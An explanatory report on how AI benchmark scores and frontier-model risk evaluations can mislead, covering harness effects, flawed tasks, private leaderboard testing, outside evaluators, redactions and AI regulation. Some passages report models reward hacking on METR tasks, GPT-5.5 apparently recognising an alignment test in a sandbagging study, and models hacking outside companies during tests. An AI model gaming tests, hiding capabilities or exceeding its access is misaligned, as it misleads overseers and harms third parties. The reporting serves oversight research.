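The clearest recent example of a harness effect is from September 2026. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its test of whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The score was 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long histories.

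OpenAI's launch table shows Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that it ran Astra in its own harness with two settings changed. But the 7.8% came from the official harness, where the model lost its reasoning after each action, as The Decoder had reported. The 92-point gain therefore reflects both a better model and a better harness. If ARC Prize's standard harness was the same for both models, the better model accounts for 55 of those points.

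OpenAI argues that every benchmark measures the surrounding software as well as the model, and that its settings are closer to real use. The costs support this, since the run with the higher score was also less expensive, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. ARC Prize replies that only a standard set-up without provider-specific settings allows fair comparisons. Both arguments are sound, because a customer deciding whether to use Astra and a researcher comparing it with a rival need different scores. ARC Prize published both scores on launch day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI then revised five of the metrics it had published.

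### Flaws in the tasks

OpenAI helped write SWE-bench Verified. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept the 500 that seemed sound. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some hidden checks required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, and others tested for features that the task didn't specify. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure improvement.

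The second problem was that models had seen the answers, since the projects and their original fixes are public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce parts of the fixes or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included the unstated parameter that the hidden checks required. The net effect on scores is unknown, because flawed checks lower them while remembered answers raise them.

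OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken too. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have checks so weak that an incomplete fix passes.

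OpenAI deserves credit for these audits, since it published the faults of a benchmark it had curated and of the one it had recommended as a replacement. But the company took 18 months to publish the first audit, and developers were advertising the scores in the meantime.

### FrontierMath

Keeping the tasks secret is one way to stop models from learning the answers. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems announced in November 2024. In December, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 25.2%, up from a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder.

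OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50. The public learned these facts in stages:

- In November 2024, Epoch AI announced the benchmark without naming OpenAI. Its contract required OpenAI's permission, which it had requested but not yet received.
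- In December, around the o3 announcement, it disclosed the funding but not the ownership or the access.
- In January 2025, it disclosed the rest, after an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the contributing mathematicians had been kept in the dark, as Fortune (2025) reported.

More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for FrontierMath. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted, in a reply to the complaint *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the organisation should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them that OpenAI was the funder. Epoch AI says the contract did allow it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, but that it hadn't done so systematically.

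OpenAI denied using the FrontierMath problems to guide o3's development. Outsiders could not properly test that claim when OpenAI published o3's 25.2% score, because Epoch AI was still finishing the holdout set.

Later results give little sign that access helped. OpenAI could see the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. The model therefore solved 25% of the hidden problems and 11% of the visible ones. The numbers are small, but if OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, it should have solved a larger share of the visible problems than of the hidden ones.

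Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It now states on its benchmark page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. The page also lists the prompt and token limits Epoch AI uses in its own runs.

Secrecy also means that fewer people can find mistakes. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI could not share the commissioned problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written agreement, which limited who could check them for errors.

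The 25.2% score is now out of date. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's model scored 87% on the first three tiers of the new version and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI ran both models in its standard harness, and Anthropic's model scored higher even though OpenAI had paid for the test and Anthropic lacked OpenAI's access to it. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems.

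### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions to leak. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million contests between 243 models on Chatbot Arena. They found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of their models under false names, and that the site published a score only for the version the developer released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it launched Llama 4, Google had 10 on the site during the first quarter of 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

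The researchers also submitted models of their own. Two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1052, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. A developer that could withdraw the lower score would have gained several places each time.

Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models also compete on the site. They disclose this, and their complaint began when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests.

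The operators of the site, now called Arena, replied that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. They said they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI, and that the ratings of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. They estimated that private testing added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this benefit shrinks as new votes come in.

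### Why the best of several tries scores too high

Suppose a model's true rating is 1200, and each test is equally likely to come out 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A single test is right on average. If a developer tests two identical copies and publishes the better result, it publishes 1190 a quarter of the time, when both tests come out low, and 1210 otherwise. The average published rating is therefore 1205, although both copies have a true rating of 1200.

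With more realistic errors that follow a bell curve, the average published score is

true score + c × s

where s is the standard error of one test and c depends on the number of independent tests. The margins that Singh and colleagues report for their identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points. A test with more votes would have a smaller one, perhaps 5.

| Identical versions tested | c | Average excess if s = 11 | Average excess if s = 5 |
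|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

The last figure matches Arena's estimate of 11 points, so that estimate is plausible for well-tested models. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced a larger gain, but their paper inconsistently gives it as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require the ratings to vary by about 65 points, far more than the voting error. The versions would then have to differ in quality, and much of the gain would be real, at least by the voters' taste.

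Arena says that helping developers find their best model is good. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that Arena had skipped the main point in its first reply, that developers could try dozens of models and leave the weaker scores unpublished. Arena promised that if a developer has tested more than 10 versions at once, it will label the score "provisional" until it receives 2,000 new votes after release. This helps, but if 2,000 votes from the private tests still count, half of the excess from picking the best score remains when the label comes off. Counting only the new votes would remove all of it.

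Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's prompts. When the researchers trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related set of 500 prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that an AI grades ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human voters. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard results correlate closely with the site's rankings.

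On a fixed benchmark, picking the best of several related versions inflates the score less than picking the best of several independent ones, as with the lawyers' similar prompts in document review. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike the related versions are. They also checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead could have been due to chance even if nobody had tested any versions in private.

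Developers can also pick the best score across settings. OpenAI states on its launch page for Astra that the scores are the highest at any level of reasoning effort. If more effort always helps, these are the scores at the top setting. Otherwise, OpenAI is publishing the best of several tries, though it discloses this.

### When the developers' scores held up

Developers may not usually exaggerate their scores. Epoch AI found no statistically significant gaps when it compared published scores with its own runs for eight leading models, one per developer, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-5's published score was 85.7%, compared with 84.5% in Epoch AI's run, and Grok 4's was 87.5%, compared with 87%. The largest gaps were for Llama 4 Maverick, whose published score was 2.8 points higher than Epoch AI's result, and Mistral Large, whose published score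 came from an outside tester and was 2.7 points lower.

This is good evidence against large-scale inflation, but the comparison could easily have missed a small amount. Among the seven models that had been tested by their developers, the published score was higher than Epoch AI's for six, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. Epoch AI's margins of error seem to come mostly from the limited number of questions. Both sides used the same questions, so that error largely cancels out when their scores are compared, and the significance test was probably too likely to miss a real difference.

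On GPQA, a tester also decides little more than the prompt and a few settings, because the developers didn't write the questions and the model only has to pick one of four answers. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and settings for one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could have been chance. The match therefore suggests that developers report honestly when somebody else wrote the test and anyone can repeat it. It doesn't show how they report results on a coding benchmark where the harness alone can move the score by 11%, or on a test they wrote themselves. It also wouldn't reveal leaked questions, because a model that has memorised an answer will get it right for both testers.

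Epoch AI had worked for OpenAI, one of the eight developers, which gave it some reason to avoid a dispute with the company. But it published its scores and method, and the questions are available to others.

### Outside runs in 2026

Developers now publish more results that others produced. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra includes scores on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, even though Astra's 61.2 is lower than the 65.7 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But on 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) described the two models as tied, perhaps because it was using a different version of the index.

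Shared settings are less common. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified, which raised scores significantly. It retested the key models and now shows only the new results by default, so that readers don't mistake a better harness for a better model. It also added results from Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Readers can now compare models in the same harness and also see how they perform in their developers' own products.

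The large developers don't seem to have agreed on common settings for their benchmark tables. OpenAI's footnotes list several mismatches. On BenchCAD, a design benchmark, the Claude scores come from a version of the test that Anthropic had modified in three ways. On a professional version of HealthBench, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader.

Eight tests in the same table are labeled "internal". They measure skills such as database migration and faults such as hallucination. Astra has the best score on all eight. This isn't a sign of cheating, since Astra also leads on most of the outside tests, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the internal ones.

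## Risk evaluations of frontier models: company frameworks and outside evaluators

AI developers also test whether a new model is dangerous. Unlike a high score on a coding benchmark, which helps sell the model, a high score on a test of weapons knowledge may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay the release.

The developer sets the rules for these tests in a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous capabilities and a threshold for each. The same company can then choose the tests, run them on its new model, judge whether the model has reached a threshold and decide whether to release it.

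### Anthropic's framework in use

Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. The policy dates from September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic applies it in long assessments such as its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

One danger it covers is automated research. If AI models do much of the work of building better models, their abilities could grow faster than people can make them safe. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

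A simple way to test a model is to give it research tasks and count how many it completes. By August 2026, Anthropic's best tests of this kind had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Models scored so high that the results no longer distinguished a strong model from a dangerous one. Anthropic has also surveyed its staff about their use of the models, and it tracks the models' progress on its own version of an index from Epoch AI.

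The August report rated the risk from automated research as low. It said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

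METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. From the report's figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

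METR also made its own estimate. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

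These data are too imprecise to show whether Anthropic had passed the threshold of 2, so the result depends on who interprets them. It may also depend on whether the threshold covers all of the acceleration or only AI's share, which METR guesses is perhaps 80%. Counting only AI's share would reduce the increase from 0.9 to about 0.7, and the estimate from 1.9 to 1.7.

| Date (2026) | Document | Position on the threshold |
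|---|---|---|
| August | Public Risk Report | Not yet a factor of 2 |
| August | Private Risk Report | Just below 2, but possibly above |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2, with high uncertainty |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on its Mythos 5.2 model | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | The company has met the threshold |

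Zinner points out that the last two entries are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. Anthropic based its November determination on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Applying a threshold this way is more cautious than waiting for a model to fail a test. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

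### Changing the thresholds

Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports, so the two reports do not give results on the same test. New versions of the policy took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July.

Some changes to the thresholds are unavoidable, because nobody can write a perfect threshold for a model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic discloses its changes. Its August report has a section on each new threshold, and its website has a marked-up copy of each new version of the policy.

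The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz still takes such documents seriously but no longer reads them as literal commitments. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he expects a developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects developers to treat an obviously risky model as over the threshold even if it technically isn't. Anthropic's November determination counts against his first prediction, because Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December, so Anthropic declared the threshold met without rewriting it first. But he wants companies to honour thresholds even when a crossing seems not to matter, and a company that can revise its own thresholds between reports can't offer much assurance that it will.

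Anthropic also revised some of its ratings in August. It raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also lowered its assessment of its past protection against known chemical and biological weapons, because it had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for misuse. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, which is to its credit, but its own checks had failed to reveal during those months that the safeguard was not working as the company believed.

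The August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude is Anthropic's own model, so it can hardly count as an outside reviewer, though it may well find gaps in an argument.

### OpenAI's advice to its evaluators

OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework and describes independent evaluations as a supplement to its own tests. In May 2026 it published advice for independent evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*.

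Under the playbook, evaluators should state what they are trying to establish, such as the most a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models. A comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model. To find the most a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest credible harness, because a weak set of tools could hide a dangerous ability.

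A test can also miss a capability if it limits the model to too few tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). In a test of hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute, a tenfold increase in the token budget improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI rightly says that such a score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If attempts are independent, this is

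expected cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ success rate

A model that succeeds in only 2% of attempts can still be dangerous, because an attacker who keeps trying at $10 per attempt would pay an average of $500 per success.

The playbook's best example concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete at a given success rate, and calls this the model's "time horizon". GPT-5.4's time horizon first appeared to be about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours.

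The reviewers' judgement more than halved the result. If a safety framework had set its threshold at 10 hours, GPT-5.4 would have been over it before the correction for cheating and under it after. A developer that made this correction itself would have an incentive to find as much cheating as possible. In this case, METR made the correction, and the playbook gives both figures.

Evaluators need some access that only the developer can give. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead to restrictions on it. The model answered almost everything correctly, but its written reasoning showed moderate or strong signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with 0% in the control condition. Without access to that reasoning, Apollo would have seen only the high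 scores.

### OpenAI's interest in the advice

In its playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to include at least a baseline run in Codex, its own coding product, when they test its models. It calls this baseline a "common floor". It also gives the command-line version of Codex as an example of a fixed harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. OpenAI hopes the playbook will inform national and international standards.

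For tests of dangerous abilities, using Codex as the baseline harness mostly works against OpenAI's commercial interest, because a better harness makes a model look more capable and so brings it closer to a threshold. Evaluators can still use a stronger harness. The advice is also realistic, since many people will use the models through Codex.

A ranking of different companies' models based on Codex alone could favour OpenAI, even if every model got the same tools, because OpenAI has more reason than its rivals to make its models work well in Codex. Codex is open source, so outsiders can examine it, but they would still need to run the comparison in several harnesses to see whether the ranking changes. The playbook allows for a fixed set of harnesses, and a standard could require such a set.

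The playbook's list of what standards should require is technical, covering the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget for each run, the methods and the validity checks. It does not include disclosure of who chose the evaluators, who paid, what the developer redacted or who set the threshold. Readers could therefore be unable to judge an evaluator's independence even if the evaluator followed the list closely. OpenAI also says that the playbook doesn't settle how to evaluate misalignment, which became the main subject of its next agreements with evaluators.

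### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators places inside Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access, and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people, reports that in negotiations both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. They also discussed having employees watch the evaluators work.

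Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November.

| Evaluator and company | Arrangement | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Risks from Anthropic's models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice |
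| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run, then the systems that monitor models |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six-week pilot | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers on site | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes broad access to the company's information. OpenAI instead gives each assessor the access it considers necessary for an agreed task, which may include unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the training run that the agreement covers. This is OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so it is a sensible place to look for problems. But the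 agreed scope leaves out problems elsewhere in the company, including some that an assessor with freer access might find by chance.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

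The review by Transluce, a research organisation that investigates AI behaviour, may be the most useful for judging tests that a vendor writes, because it examines the tests themselves. Goodfire, which specialises in explaining how models work internally, provides less of an outside check because the main readers of its assessments will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might still buy it.

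### Payment

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments or model evaluations. It accepts access and free tokens from companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It depends more on the access than on the tokens. Of the 15 evaluation reports it lists, METR produced 12 in partnership with the developers. The other three concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. An evaluator that offends a developer of closed models may lose the chance to test its next model before release.

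Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, Accenture, a consultancy whose main business is helping customers adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. But one of Anthropic's criteria for independence is that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without the money, though the team doing the work might not be.

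Anthropic admits the problem. It said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), but no such fund was ready to pay for the work.

Developers also choose who tests their models and can refuse outside evaluation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

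### Redactions and the right to publish

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions of sensitive information. For the assessment of its research speed, it could require METR to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

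There are serious safety reasons for the redactions as well as commercial ones. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But redaction means readers have to trust METR's judgement, because they can't check whether a particular redaction was necessary.

METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which helps readers compare reports. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could say that no important information was missing except where the text noted it. Readers can reasonably put more weight on the published evidence in that report than in the November one.

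A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report or the missing information, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, so it doesn't seem to have used the redactions to hide an unwelcome finding.

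Assessors at OpenAI can publish independently, but the company may redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's rights to describe the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

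A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, since one employee may misunderstand another team's work. But the rule also applies when an employee says that colleagues skipped a test. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers at least know where a gap is.

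### Whether outside findings changed anything

The clearest effect of an outside review so far has been on Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) reviewed the part that called the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion.

Much of the dispute was about a staff survey. METR objected to its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument left out a simpler danger, that AI could greatly speed up research before it automated the whole job. Anthropic prepared a revised version, which METR also reviewed.

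METR agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk was very low, but relied partly on evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests. By METR's account, the report reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. The conclusion was either lucky or based on knowledge that the report did not contain.

The events of November look more like a changed decision. METR published its doubts about the threshold on 5 November, and Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November. But an earlier version of the prospectus had already warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" it, and the company attributed the change to its expectations and rate of progress. METR may have influenced the timing or the wording, but the dates alone don't prove that it did.

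There appears to be no public case in which an outside evaluator's finding stopped a company from releasing a frontier model. One reason may be that the models were safe enough to release. Another is that no evaluator has the power to stop a release. Companies could also have delayed a model after a bad result without telling the public.

### Current legal duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and justify any material change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't set capability thresholds or require an outside evaluation, so a developer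 can comply by truthfully reporting that no outside evaluator took part.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models. Those that sign must write a safety and security framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and normally let independent outside evaluators test it. They can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The developer still decides what level of risk is acceptable and picks the evaluator.

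### Auditors and licensed verifiers

Several proposals would make outside checks more regular. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine whole companies, including their security, their internal use of AI and how they make safety decisions. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking only the ones the company prefers. Their conclusions would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held.

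Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company more broadly. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. As of January 2026, existing practice had reached only the lowest level. METR's access at Anthropic seems closer to the second, although a second-level audit would examine more than research speed.

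Many of the paper's proposed safeguards concern independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. In some cases, regulators could see the full report when the public gets a redacted one, which would have helped with METR's November assessment.

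Six of the paper's writers worked for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, all of which OpenAI later chose as assessors. They know the obstacles better than most, but more demand for audits also means more work and influence for their organisations. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would license private "independent verification organisations" to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) supports the bill by citing two incidents that came to light in July. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic then checked its records and discovered that, months earlier, its models had hacked three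 other companies because a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access.

Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies disclosed them. The argument is convincing for Anthropic, which did not notice the break-ins when they happened. It is less convincing for OpenAI, because Hugging Face's security team had also spotted suspicious activity and could have gone public. A verifier who visited once a year might have missed both companies' failures.

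They also want the law to create a market for verification, with insurers eventually relying on the results. A market would attract skilled people, but if developers choose and pay their verifiers, strict verifiers may lose customers to lenient ones, and the licensing body would have to notice the leniency. The rules on who chooses and pays verifiers therefore matter as much as the licence.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

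Amodei proposed federal rules on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. White's letter to the British committee calls this a "speed limit" that keeps humans involved in AI development.

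David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies shaping regulation to serve themselves, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic's commercial interest is obvious. It has filed to sell shares to the public, and it already has the staff and evaluators that such rules would require, while a smaller rival would have to start from nothing.

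The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A waiting period would hurt the leading companies most, including Anthropic, because they have much stronger models to put to work. The costs of risk assessments and resident evaluators fall more heavily on small firms, but a law could exempt those firms, as California's law does from its strictest duties.

Capture could also happen later, when someone writes the thresholds and tests. If the law left those to each developer, Anthropic could meet the risk assessment requirement with a framework much like its current one, which it would still be free to revise.

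## European AI standards: companies on the committee and self-assessment under the law

In the European Union, committees that include AI vendors write much of the technical detail behind the law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Articles 9 to 15 cover matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, and Article 17 requires the vendor to have a quality management system. The risk that remains after precautions must be "acceptable" and the level of accuracy "appropriate", but the Act gives no figure for either.

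### From a legal requirement to a standard

The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to fill in the details of the law. When they finish a standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if it passes, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, Article 40 presumes that a product meeting this harmonised standard complies with the legal requirements the standard covers, though an authority can still challenge the product.

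Vendors may prove compliance without following a standard, though following one is usually easiest. The EU has used standards to regulate products such as toys and medical devices since 1985. According to researchers cited in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show respect for fundamental rights. Writing a test for discrimination is harder than writing one for whether a toy is flammable.

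If the standards bodies fail to deliver, Article 41 lets the European Commission write "common specifications" itself. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

Article 43, as adopted in 2024, decides who carries out the conformity assessment. Annex III lists the high-risk uses.

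| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Education, hiring, credit scoring and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The vendor |
| Biometrics (point 1 of Annex III), where the vendor has fully applied harmonised standards | The vendor or an outside body, as the vendor prefers |
| Biometrics, where standards are missing or the vendor hasn't fully applied them | An outside body |
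| AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Whoever those rules require |

In biometrics, following the standards can remove the need for an outside assessor. For the other uses in Annex III, the vendor may assess its own system even if no standard exists.

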